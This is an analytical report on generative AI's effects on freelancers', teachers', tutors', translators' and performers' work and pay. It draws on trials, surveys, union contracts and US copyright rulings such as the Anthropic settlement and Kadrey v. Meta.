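*Using the Tool That Replaces You* draws on interviews conducted between May and August 2025 with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. They worked mostly in design, software and marketing, for clients on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. Twenty-one used generative AI in their own work, sixteen said it was replacing freelance work, and thirteen were in both groups.

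Of the sixteen freelancers who saw replacement happening, eleven expected it to happen to others. They thought AI would replace beginners and people who didn't update their skills, basic tasks such as banners, or other trades. One web developer, for instance, thought AI was very bad for graphic designers and writers but that web work was still in high demand. These freelancers saw learning to use AI as a way to stay among the people it would help.

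The study calls their position an adoption bind. Each freelancer has good reason to use AI, because those who don't will be slower than their rivals. But when everyone can produce a logo in minutes, clients stop paying for days of work. A student who had left graphic design said freelancers used to have an informal rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people now do it for one, two or three. He first blamed inexperienced newcomers for undercutting the others, then AI and design-template sites such as Canva.

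The interviews describe how such a bind could work but do not prove that it is driving prices down. Only three people talked directly about pressure on prices, and none said that using AI had lowered what they could charge. Twenty-five of the 30 interviewees were students, whom the interviewer found through personal contacts and Facebook groups. A better test would track two things over several years: the price clients offer for the same kind of task and the share of jobs that go to new accounts. If the bind is real, prices should fall as the task gets faster, and newcomers should win less of the work.

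### What people gain from using AI

Some workers also report gains from AI. In the Bangladeshi study, a marketing freelancer said his work took much less time than before, and a student who builds websites said AI now wrote about 40 per cent of her code. Anna, who owns the Chinese translation company, prepares for conference interpreting much faster by using AI to study the subject and collect its vocabulary. Her company concentrates on medical work, and its revenue has been steady since 2023, though below its peak.

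Results from Gallup suggest that artists use AI mainly in the early stages of a project, where it lets them produce variations quickly. A third of the novelists in the Cambridge survey used it, mostly for tasks such as looking up information. Adobe, which sells AI tools to designers, surveyed more than 400 creative professionals in early 2026. In Adobe's *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026), one design manager said AI had suggested ways of presenting information that the manager might not have considered. Adobe's later study, *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), covers 1,433 creators and finds that job advertisements for creative professionals rose over six months. Six months is a short record, and Adobe has an obvious interest in these results, as the artists' associations have in theirs.

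A few artists have gained from other people's use of AI. One illustrator in the Carnegie Mellon study said AI had brought in customers who cared about handmade things. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection* reports that some illustrators and their agencies did well in 2025, and attributes this partly to demand for visibly human work. Such demand may help artists with a recognisable style more than those who draw icons and simple advertisements.

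Using AI does not seem to have made creative workers like it. Only 10 per cent of the professionals in Creative Boom's survey thought its overall effect on their industry was positive, while 58 per cent called it mixed and 28 per cent negative. Among British copywriters, use rose from 59 to 74 per cent in two years. Yet 64 per cent of those surveyed by ProCopywriters would press a button to erase generative AI from the world, up from 45 per cent in 2025. Being required to use AI explains at most part of this opposition. Even if every copywriter required to use it would press the button, at least another 29 per cent of all respondents would do so without being under that requirement. ProCopywriters did not ask for their reasons, which could be environmental or ethical as well as financial.

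The same survey suggests that copywriters have become warier of freelancing, which used to be the usual next step for a dissatisfied employee. Two thirds of the employed copywriters wanted some change of role within a year, but only 5 per cent were thinking of going freelance. The median freelancer earned £33,000, compared with £48,000 for the median employee, and half of the freelancers had been paid late at least once in the past year.

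## Teachers' workload, jobs and pay

Schoolteachers are salaried, so software that writes worksheets does not directly threaten their jobs. But education also includes work that is closer to freelancing, such as marking exams, tutoring, writing language courses and teaching university classes by the hour. So far AI has mostly changed teachers' workload in schools, and the clearest job losses are in this freelance-like work.

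### What sets the number of teachers

Software that halves planning time doesn't change how many teachers a school needs to cover its classes. A primary school with 600 pupils in classes of 30 needs 20 teachers teaching at any one time, because it is legally responsible for the children and can't leave a class with a chatbot. England guarantees teachers at least a tenth of their timetabled time for planning and marking, so the school needs about 22 full-time teachers to keep all 20 classes covered.

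A government could still use the saving to cut teaching posts. If it reduced the planning allowance from 10 to 5 per cent, the same school would need about 21 teachers, 5 per cent fewer than before. It could also permit larger classes. Unions would fight both changes, which would be public political decisions.

Saving teachers time could also raise employment where schools struggle to fill posts. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT* cites a review that linked efforts to reduce workload with better teacher retention.

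Falling enrolment is currently a bigger threat to teaching jobs than AI. The US National Center for Education Statistics projects about 5 per cent fewer public-school pupils in 2031 than in 2022. The federal pandemic aid that had paid for extra staff in American school districts also ran out in 2024. A fall in teacher numbers during these years would therefore not be evidence that AI had reduced them.

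Pay scales and budgets also determine salaries. *Teacher Well-Being, Pay, and Intentions to Leave in 2026* (Steiner, Levine and Doan, 2026) found that American teachers' total pay made up an average of 60 per cent of their household's income, compared with 68 per cent for similar working adults. There is no evidence that AI caused the difference. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant change in teachers' earnings where employers encouraged chatbot use.

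### Two English trials of lesson planning

*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 259 science teachers at 68 secondary schools in the summer term of 2024. It was run for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that tests teaching methods. Teachers in half of the schools, chosen at random, used ChatGPT to prepare lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13 and received a guide to using it well. The others avoided generative AI for those lessons. In the last five weeks of the ten-week trial, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, compared with 81.5 minutes for the others, which is 25.3 minutes or 31 per cent less.

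The researchers counted only science lessons for those two year groups, about five hours of teaching a week, so a teacher who used ChatGPT for her whole timetable might save more. A panel of science teachers compared samples of the two groups' materials without knowing how they were made, and found no difference in quality. But Poet and Aston acknowledge in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that the teachers chose which materials to submit and probably sent their best.

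The foundation's next trial tested Aila, a free planning tool built around England's national curriculum. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* gives the results for 464 teachers at 108 primary schools in autumn 2025. Teachers encouraged to use Aila spent two and a half hours a week on preparation, compared with three hours and 19 minutes for those told not to use it. This saving of 49 minutes probably understates what AI as a whole can do, because the comparison group could use other AI tools. The Research Schools Network's *Can AI save us time and reduce workload* had earlier relayed to teachers a promise of a much larger saving, three to four hours a week, which is about as long as the comparison group spent on all its preparation.

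Both savings are surprisingly large for how little the teachers used ChatGPT. They used it for about a third of their lessons, usually for a single activity such as a quiz, yet they saved almost a third of their total planning time. If those lessons normally took an average amount of time to plan, ChatGPT must have eliminated nearly all of that work.

Aila's result is even odder. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, teachers used it for around 7 per cent of lessons in an average week. For a teacher who gives 25 lessons a week, that is fewer than two lessons, and Aila would have had to save nearly half an hour on each to produce this result. But the comparison group spent only eight minutes on average preparing each lesson.

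Teachers may have reserved the software for the few lessons they had to plan from scratch, which take much longer than reusing last year's slides. Aila's makers designed it for those lessons. But the teachers recorded their own time in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in, so some may have rounded down their hours because they expected AI to help. Random assignment does not remove that bias. The direction of both results is credible, but the exact number of minutes is less so.

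### Minutes in trials, hours in surveys

Teachers report much larger savings in surveys. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), commissioned by the Walton Family Foundation, surveyed 2,232 American public-school teachers about AI. Those who used it at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week, which Gallup presents as six extra weeks a year.

Gallup asked teachers how much time AI saved on each of six tasks, to the nearest half hour, and added up the answers. A teacher who saved 20 minutes on each task would round each answer up to half an hour, for a total of three hours instead of two. Teachers also had to guess how long each task would have taken without AI. Only about a third of the teachers used AI weekly, and the average saving across all teachers was 2.3 hours at schools with an AI policy and 1.7 hours at schools without one.

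*Shiksha Copilot* (2025) compared teachers' planning time in low-resource Indian schools before and after they received an AI planning assistant. Teachers saved an average of 2.02 hours a week, largely because they no longer had to write out plans by hand in a required format. The standard deviation was 4.1 hours, twice the average, so many teachers probably saved no time or took longer. The study had no comparison group, so it could not rule out other causes, such as a quieter time of year.

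In Britain, YouGov polled 1,033 teachers in June 2026 for Bett, an education-technology trade show. Kenney reports in *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests* that regular AI users tended to save one or two hours a week.

| Source | Teachers | Method | Weekly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | English secondary science teachers asked to use ChatGPT | Random assignment and diaries, two year groups only | 25 minutes |
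| Education Endowment Foundation | English primary teachers encouraged to use Aila | Random assignment and diaries | 49 minutes |
| *Shiksha Copilot* | Indian teachers given a planning assistant | Before and after, no comparison group | 2.0 hours |
| Kenney | British teachers who used AI at least weekly | Own estimates | Usually 1 to 2 hours |
| Gallup | All American public-school teachers | Own estimates, six tasks | 1.7 to 2.3 hours |
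| Gallup | Those who used AI at least weekly | Own estimates, six tasks | 5.9 hours |

The Aila trial's average includes teachers who hardly used Aila, so it should be compared with Gallup's average for all teachers. That average is about two hours a week, or 4 per cent of the 50-hour week that American teachers report, and is a little over twice the saving in the trial. Gallup's 5.9 hours, about seven times the trial's saving, covers only weekly users. Gallup also counted marking and administration, which the trial left out. Teachers' estimates may therefore be fairly honest, and the main mistake would be to apply the weekly users' figure to all teachers.

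### Where the saved time went

In a YouGov survey of British teachers, 51 per cent of those who used AI said it had eased their workload, but only 35 per cent said they worked fewer hours. Another 55 per cent worked the same hours, and 4 per cent worked more.

Teachers in the ChatGPT trial typically spent the time they saved on other planning or teaching tasks, though some reduced their overall workload. American teachers told Gallup that they gave more detailed feedback, wrote to parents or went home at a more reasonable time. Conscientious teachers can easily fill a spare hour with marking or improving lessons, in which case pupils may gain more from the time saved than the teachers do.

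Singapore is a useful case because about three quarters of its teachers use AI. Stomp's *Three-quarters of Singapore teachers use AI, more than double overseas peers* gives figures from TALIS, an international survey of teachers. Between 2018 and 2024, teachers' weekly marking fell from 7.5 to 6.4 hours, but lesson preparation rose by 0.9 hours and the total working week rose from 46 to 47.3 hours. ChatGPT existed for less than two of those six years, so it can explain only part of these changes.

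AI also does little about some of the hardest parts of the job. In RAND's *Teachers' Stress, Burnout Continue to Outpace Those of Other Working Adults* (2026), 52 per cent of American teachers named managing pupils' behaviour as a source of stress, making it the most common answer. Low pay also ranked high, as did work outside contract hours, which planning tools could help with.

Marking is another common complaint. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 40 per cent of teachers say too much marking causes them stress, according to the organisation's *TALIS 2024 Insights and Interpretations* (2025). Yet teachers seldom use AI for it. Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 64 per cent of teachers who used AI generated lesson plans or activities with it, while marking was among the least common uses. In a February 2026 survey for the National Education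 Union's *State of education*, 76 per cent of teachers in English state schools used AI for work, but only 7 per cent used it for marking.

### Checking, cheating and new kinds of assessment

Teachers spend some of the time that AI saves on checking its output. They have to make sure that a generated worksheet is accurate, suits the class and follows from the previous lesson. In the Chartered College of Teaching's *From novelty to normal*, 35 per cent of teachers who didn't use AI believed it would save no time because of this checking. The trials suggest that they are too pessimistic about planning, since the diaries covered all preparation time and still showed a saving. But the science teachers who saved the most time included those who were less sure of their subject, who were also the least equipped to notice a mistake.

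The planning trials did not count the time that teachers spend dealing with pupils' use of AI. The OECD (2025) found that seven in ten teachers worried about AI and cheating. In the YouGov poll, 57 per cent of secondary teachers suspected that at least one pupil had handed in AI-assisted work without permission in the previous four weeks. If a teacher suspected three essays in that time and spent an hour on each, comparing it with earlier work, questioning the pupil and writing to the parents, this would take 45 minutes a week, almost as much time as Aila saved. Nobody has measured this work as carefully as planning, so the net effect on secondary teachers' workload is uncertain.

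Some teachers would rather change the assessment than investigate cheating. In the same poll, 29 per cent wanted to replace coursework with supervised writing in class, and 30 per cent wanted to keep coursework but use better detection software. Supervised writing would remove many disputes, but it takes up lesson time and requires redesigning the course. Schools have given little help with such decisions. Gallup's *Unclear and Unrealistic Expectations Threaten Teacher Retention and Wellbeing* (2026) found that 58 per cent of American teachers had received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback.

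### What happened in Turkish classrooms

Pupils may learn less from a worksheet even when a panel judges it good. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth tested this possibility in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a study at a chain of private schools in Turkey. They gave randomly chosen teachers a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum. Over ten weeks in spring 2025, the teachers used it mainly for lecture notes, assignments and exams.

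The trial covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils. Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their classes less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower, which would put the average pupil at about the 46th percentile of the comparison group. Average exam results did not change, but results and confidence both fell among pupils whose teachers' classes had done poorly before the trial.

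In *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, Barshay (2026) reports Sungu's guess that the result arises because stronger teachers revise what the software produces, while weaker ones may use it unchanged. The researchers did not watch lessons or read the generated materials, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools. If the result holds elsewhere, a school system could not safely rely on AI to staff classrooms with cheaper, less capable teachers.

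### Tutors and homework help

Private tutoring is easier to cut than a class of 30, because a family can cancel next week's session. Some schoolteachers also earn part of their income from tutoring. RAND found that nearly a third of American teachers have a job outside their school system and work an average of 13 hours a week at it. Those who tutor or mark exams could lose that income to AI while their salaries stay the same.

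In a randomised trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) tested an AI tool that suggests to tutors how to respond to pupils during live online sessions. Pupils whose tutors had access to the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master the lesson's topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of lower-rated tutors. The tool also led tutors to make more use of strategies that help pupils understand.

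Weaker tutors gained most here, the opposite of the Turkish result. This is probably because the tutor still had to talk the pupil through the problem, whereas a classroom teacher could hand out a generated worksheet unchanged. The effect on tutors' pay is unclear. A company could sell better tutoring at the same price, or it could hire less experienced tutors, give them the software and pay them less.

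Other products work without a human tutor. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes an experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on a test they took unaided, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. The researchers assigned access at random, but students seem to have chosen how to use it, so the more motivated ones may have used it as a tutor. A general chatbot can evidently do part of a tutor's job, at least for a motivated undergraduate.

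The British government announced a trial of AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils in January 2026. In the National Education Union's survey, 14 per cent of teachers supported the plan and 49 per cent opposed it. One teacher called it "just another cost-cutting tool". Others thought that pupils who need tutors often need company and encouragement as well as explanations. If they are right, AI will threaten tutors of motivated students first and affect tutors of struggling children much less. But many disadvantaged pupils never had a paid tutor, so an AI tutor often wouldn't take a human tutor's place.

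Homework help had no such protection. Chegg, an American company, sold subscriptions to step-by-step answers to homework questions and paid freelance experts to write many of them. In May 2023 it told investors that ChatGPT was reducing new sign-ups, and its shares lost almost half their value in a day. In October 2025 it cut 388 jobs, 45 per cent of its staff, and blamed AI and the loss of visitors from Google, whose search results now included AI-written answers.

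The end of remote learning probably explains some of Chegg's early weakness, because the pandemic had inflated demand for online help. American undergraduate numbers rose in 2023 and 2024, so falling enrolment does not explain the later decline. Chegg is therefore one of the clearer cases of AI replacing a paid service. The layoff figure leaves out the freelance experts, who lost work when students asked a chatbot instead.

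### Exam markers in Texas

Automation can greatly reduce the need for human markers where marking is a separate job. In 2024 Texas began using software to mark most written answers in its annual school tests. The Texas Education Agency expected to hire fewer than 2,000 temporary human markers, compared with about 6,000 the year before, and to save $15 million to $20 million a year. People would still re-mark about a quarter of the answers, including those on which the software was unsure.

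The number of people marking Texas's tests fell by two thirds in a single year. Automation almost certainly caused the drop, since neither enrolment nor a budget crisis explains it. But the starting total, in 2023, was unusually high because Texas had just redesigned the tests to include many more written answers. Automation therefore partly avoided hiring that the redesign would otherwise have required. The saving is roughly $4,000 to $5,000 for each marker no longer needed, which suggests that markers lost seasonal earnings rather than a full living.

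The software learned to score answers from a few thousand that people had already marked. It wrote nothing, so it was not generative AI either. This kind of marking could be automated before ChatGPT because the state needs only a score. Classroom teachers have to explain to pupils what went wrong and defend the mark to parents, which may be why so few teachers hand marking over.

### Duolingo's contractors

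Duolingo, the language-learning app, relied on contractors to write and translate exercises. Around the end of 2023, it ended the contracts of about a tenth of them and gave AI as part of the reason. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told staff that the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. The same week, the company launched 148 courses that it had made with generative AI in about a year. Its first 100 had taken about 12 years.

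Budget cuts and a shortage of learners are poor explanations for the contractors' loss of work, because Duolingo's revenue and user numbers were growing quickly. Cheaper production greatly increased the number of courses, but software produced most of the added courses, so the increase did not bring the contractors' work back. The company said it was not replacing permanent employees. It has not published how many contractors lost work or how much they had earned, so the loss of income is unknown.

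### University teaching by the hour

Nearly half of the teachers at American colleges and universities work part-time, many on contracts that last one term. A university can shrink this workforce by not renewing contracts, and it often pays separately for marking, based on a set time allowance. Suppose it allows 20 minutes an essay, then cuts this to 10 because AI drafts the feedback. A lecturer with 120 essays would lose 20 hours' pay. If half the essays need a closer look because students may have used AI, she could do more work than before for half the marking pay.

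During a strike by graduate teaching staff in March 2024, a dean at Boston University suggested that professors could use generative AI to give feedback or lead discussions. The university then said it did not believe AI could replace the graduate teachers. The same year, California passed a law requiring the instructor of record for each community-college course to be a qualified person. Those colleges cannot put software in charge of a course, but they could still use it to give one lecturer more students.

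There is little direct evidence that AI has reduced the number of these posts. Many universities have been cutting staff because foreign enrolment fell, costs rose or governments reduced funding, and hourly paid teachers usually lose their jobs first. Comparing marking-heavy courses with laboratory or studio courses at the same universities would help separate AI's effect from the effects of those other causes, since a budget cut should affect both kinds of course.

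### The closure of Monterey's translation programmes

The Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California, is one of the best-known schools for translators and interpreters. In 2025 it announced that its in-person graduate programmes would end in the summer of 2027. 樊 reports that many observers regard AI as the main cause of the closure.

Middlebury College, which owns the institute, gave financial reasons. The institute accounted for more than half of a projected deficit of about $14 million and had struggled to attract enough students. It is also closing programmes in subjects such as nuclear non-proliferation and environmental policy, where graduates have not lost work to translation software. AI therefore can't be the whole explanation, and may not be the largest part.

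Cardiff University in Wales is a similar case. In January 2025 it proposed closing modern languages and translation, but also nursing, music and ancient history. The university blamed a deficit and a fall in applications from abroad. It later decided to keep languages on a smaller scale.

AI could still have contributed by changing students' expectations. A graduate degree in translation is expensive, and an applicant who reads that machines are taking over the trade may choose another subject before any jobs disappear. Researchers could test for this by comparing applications for translation with applications for other language-related degrees at the same universities, before and after 2022. If applications for translation fell much more, lower foreign enrolment alone would not explain the difference.

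Figures from China suggest that translation work is changing more than it is disappearing. Peng Tianyang, the Beijing dean cited earlier, put the number of people working in translation there at about 6.87 million, still growing by 0.9 per cent a year. The industry's output fell in 2025, although the official total excludes many technology firms that now sell AI translation. Employers increasingly want people who know several languages or also have a specialism such as law. This demand would favour degrees that combine translation with another subject and weaken the position of lecturers who teach only general translation.

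### Training, unions and bans on student use

Many teachers have had to learn about AI without their school's help. Gallup found that 68 per cent of American teachers received no AI training from their school or district in the 2024–25 school year. In the British poll of June 2026, 41 per cent had no training or support from their school. Teachers at American schools with an AI policy saved about half an hour a week more than those at schools without one, but schools that write policies may also have keener staff.

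Unions have mostly sought a say in how schools use the technology. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million training academy with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union hopes to reach 400,000 teachers in five years, at less than $60 each, which is enough for a short course. Teachers get training that their employers have not provided, though the funders also get access to a large group of possible customers. The National Education Union in England wants regulation of AI in schools, and its general secretary, Daniel Kebede, thinks the government is taking a risk by introducing AI tutors before anyone properly understands their effects.

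In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. These measures should make the rules easier to explain and keep AI tutors out of many classrooms for now. Pupils can still use chatbots at home, so teachers who set homework will have to judge whether a chatbot wrote it.

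The bans also limit how quickly districts could replace tutors or classroom assistants with software. Even without bans, pupils would probably need supervision. If they respond as Contractor and Reyes's undergraduates did, those who have AI write for them will soon lose what they gained. A teacher would therefore usually still have to make sure that pupils use AI to learn.

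## What contracts and court cases show about pay and bargaining power

In 2023 Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike partly over AI, and their unions won written limits on how studios may use it. Authors and publishers have mostly sued AI companies instead, for using their work. The resulting contracts and judgments help to show who can demand payment and for what, though they don't measure how much income anyone has lost to AI.

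### The screenwriters' terms

The Writers Guild of America first proposed barring studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology, according to Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*. After a strike of almost five months, the two sides agreed on the terms that the Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence* sets out.

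Under the central clause, AI is not a writer, so nothing it generates counts as "literary material", the contract's term for a writer's work. This matters because studios pay less for a rewrite than for a new screenplay. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for a first screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the clause, the studio could generate a draft with AI, hire a writer to fix it and save $60,000. Under the contract, that writer counts as the first writer and earns the full fee. The AI draft can't reduce her screen credit either. Belgian translators had no such rule when agencies moved them to post-editing at three fifths of the old rate.

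Companies must also tell writers if any material they hand over came from AI. A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it. By contrast, a third of British copywriters say they are required to use it. The Guild reserved the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts is illegal.

None of this obliges a studio to commission any scripts. The Writers Guild of America says in its *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* that the industry has contracted, reducing the number of jobs and straining the union's health fund. Repairing that fund was a main aim of the union's 2026 negotiations. The companies agreed to contribute $280 million in new money over four years, while most minimum fees rise by only 1.5 per cent in the first year and 3 per cent in each of the next three.

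The 2026 deal keeps the earlier AI protections and adds a requirement that a company tell the Guild if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system. The Guild can then ask to discuss payment, but the company doesn't have to pay the writers anything. Studios usually own the copyright in scripts they commission, so screenwriters can't sell such a licence themselves.

### Actors and their digital replicas

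A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin from the actors' union, explains the terms that ended the 2023 strike. A producer who wants to scan an actor must normally give 48 hours' notice and get her consent. The producer owns the replica but needs new consent to use it in another project, and usually has to pay her again.

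The price of using an actor's digital replica depends on how long the actor would have worked. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections* explains that the producer estimates in good faith how many days the scenes would have taken to film in person, then pays the actor's daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher, for those days. An actor who charges $1,500 a day earns $4,500, plus residuals, for scenes that would have taken three days. The producer may still save on travel and crew but not on the actor's wage, which removes one of the main reasons to use a replica.

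Consent protects actors less when they can't afford to lose the job. A star can refuse a scan and keep the part, but a producer can easily replace an extra who refuses. *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) quotes Shaan Sharma, a union board member who voted against the deal, as saying that "consent at the time of employment isn't consent" but coercion.

Actors ratified a new four-year contract in June 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The table shows the main changes, as given in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

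| Use of AI | Before | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replica the producer did not create | Consent needed, pay negotiable | At least the day rate, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them |
| Replica used to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films and programmes that begin shooting from July 2027 |
| Replica used during a strike | Allowed if the actor had already consented | Not allowed where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
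| Wholly synthetic performer in a human role | Notice to the union, then bargaining | Also has to bring "significant additional value" |
| Licensing performances to train commercial AI | No specific duty to notify | Notice to the union, which can ask to discuss pay |

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that resembles no identifiable actor, so no individual can consent or be paid. The union therefore has to bargain on behalf of whoever would have played the part. It can take violations to arbitration and seek more than the pay that actor would have received. The "significant additional value" test is vague, and nobody will know how strict it is until arbitrators have applied it.

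The union's 2025 contract for commercials sets a price instead. If an advertisement features a synthetic performer alongside at least one human principal on camera, the producer must pay one and a half session fees plus pension and health contributions, according to DLA Piper (2025). The synthetic performer therefore costs more in session fees than a human paid the minimum rate. A fixed price is easier to enforce than a judgement about artistic value.

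Video-game performers won a new agreement in 2025 after striking for almost a year. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that companies must pay for voice replicas by the line, at roughly ten words a line, and must report how they used replicas no later than 90 days after a game's release. For most uses, companies can't obtain a performer's consent for future games when they first hire them, which partly answers Sharma's objection. Minimum pay rose by 15.17 per cent on ratification and rises by 3 per cent each November until 2027, a total increase of about 26 per cent.

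However, the law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that these AI protections generally depend on whether the result is "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer. A company that blended many voices into one nobody recognised might owe those performers nothing under the replica rules.

The film and television contracts last until mid-2030, a year longer than usual. Unions normally can't strike while a contract is in force, so writers and actors may have to work under terms written for the AI of early 2026.

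### Freelancers without a collective agreement

Studios hire most screenwriters and actors as employees and bargain with them through a single association, so a strike can halt production across the industry. Most illustrators, translators, copywriters and novelists are independent contractors with no collective agreement, and competition law can stop them from negotiating one.

American law lets employees bargain together over pay, but it generally treats each freelancer as a separate business. If freelancers agree on a minimum rate, they risk breaking the law against price-fixing. In 1997 the Federal Trade Commission ruled that the International Association of Conference Interpreters had illegally fixed its members' fees. A translators' association that told its members to refuse post-editing below eight cents a word would run a similar risk. It could safely publish advice on contracts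 and lobby for new laws, but neither would set a minimum rate.

The European Union has been more permissive since 2022, when the European Commission said it would not act against collective agreements between self-employed people who work alone and clients with at least ten staff or more than €2 million in annual turnover. Being allowed to bargain doesn't give workers leverage, though. Translators have less of it than lead actors, because an agency can send a file to somebody in another country, or to a machine, while a studio can't easily replace a lead actor halfway through filming.

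### How copyright affects income

Freelancers' main legal claim on AI companies is copyright, which lets its owner charge others for copying a work or refuse to let them. But copyright protects particular works, not styles or jobs. An illustrator whose client switches to an image generator can't claim for the lost commission, even if the new pictures imitate her general style. A translator who sold the copyright in her translation can't claim a licence fee either, because any fee would go to the new owner.

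In the United States, AI companies defend training as fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. A "transformative" use, which has a new purpose or character, is more likely to be fair. Creators' incomes matter mainly when judges assess the market effect.

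### The $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over them, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) notes that Alsup's ruling still allows AI companies to train on books they acquire legally. Under that ruling, Anthropic could have bought a second-hand copy of each book and scanned it for training without paying the authors.

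The Anthropic settlement covers 482,460 works, and owners had claimed 91 per cent of them by April, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The court estimated the payment at about $3,000 per work, four times the legal minimum of $750. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation of $3,127 per work after lawyers' fees and costs.

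By default, authors of non-educational books whose contracts are still in force split the money equally with the publisher. The author of one such book would receive about $1,560, a little more than a week's pay for the median American staff writer. The publisher Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stands to receive about $21 million.

Many authors get nothing from Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement because it covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. One novelist complained that her publisher had failed to register three of her books but would take half the payment for two others. Authors whose books are excluded can still sue. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that authors who accept the money can also sue over what Claude produces or anything Anthropic did from 25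 August 2025 onwards.

Two groups of lawyers appealed over fees, and a class member appealed over issues including the unregistered books. The administrator nevertheless expected to send the first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, in the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

### Market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Because he found the use highly transformative, the authors had to win decisively on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). They had offered no evidence of it, so Meta won. But Chhabria thought authors with better evidence could often win using a theory known as market dilution.

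An author who claims dilution argues that a company copied her novels to build a system that can produce endless competing novels, and that these take her readers. The AI-written books don't have to resemble any particular human one, whereas the harm in an ordinary copyright case comes from a copy that people buy instead of the original. Chhabria expected the effect to be small for famous authors and larger for unknown writers of, say, romances or spy stories. Alsup had rejected the idea, likening it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books.

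The US Copyright Office accepted the dilution theory in its May 2025 report on AI training. It reasoned that the law's reference to the effect on a work's "potential market" is broad enough to include dilution, though it acknowledged that this reading was new. Courts don't have to follow the report.

To win this way, an author would probably have to show that AI books took some of her sales and that training on copyrighted books made those AI books better competitors. A fall in sales alone wouldn't be enough, because readers may have moved to audiobooks or lost interest in the genre. A comparison of sales between genres with many AI-written books and genres with few, like the Pixiv study's comparison of franchises, would be closer to what a court needs.

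Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment also provides some evidence on the effect of training. Trained readers initially preferred human prose, but they preferred the AI's prose after it was fine-tuned on an author's books. However, each fine-tuned model concentrated on one author. A company that trained a general model on millions of books could argue that leaving out any one writer's novels would have made no difference. Surveys in which authors say AI has cost them money would help little with either question.

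In June 2026 the authors suing Meta asked Judge Chhabria to let them appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported their argument that judges had already answered a new question differently.

### The first ruling from an appeals court

On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court became the first to rule on whether training AI can be fair use. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, had built a legal search tool using headnotes, the short summaries that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its Westlaw service. The court upheld an earlier judgment against Ross. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called Ross's use of the headnotes "minimally transformative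 at best" because the tool did much the same job as Westlaw.

Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the reasoning in Thomson Reuters v. Ross threatens companies such as Meta. There are good reasons to doubt that it will apply easily to generative AI. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross's tool found passages in existing court opinions and generated no text. It also competed directly with the source of its training material, whereas a chatbot has many uses besides replacing the novels it was trained on.

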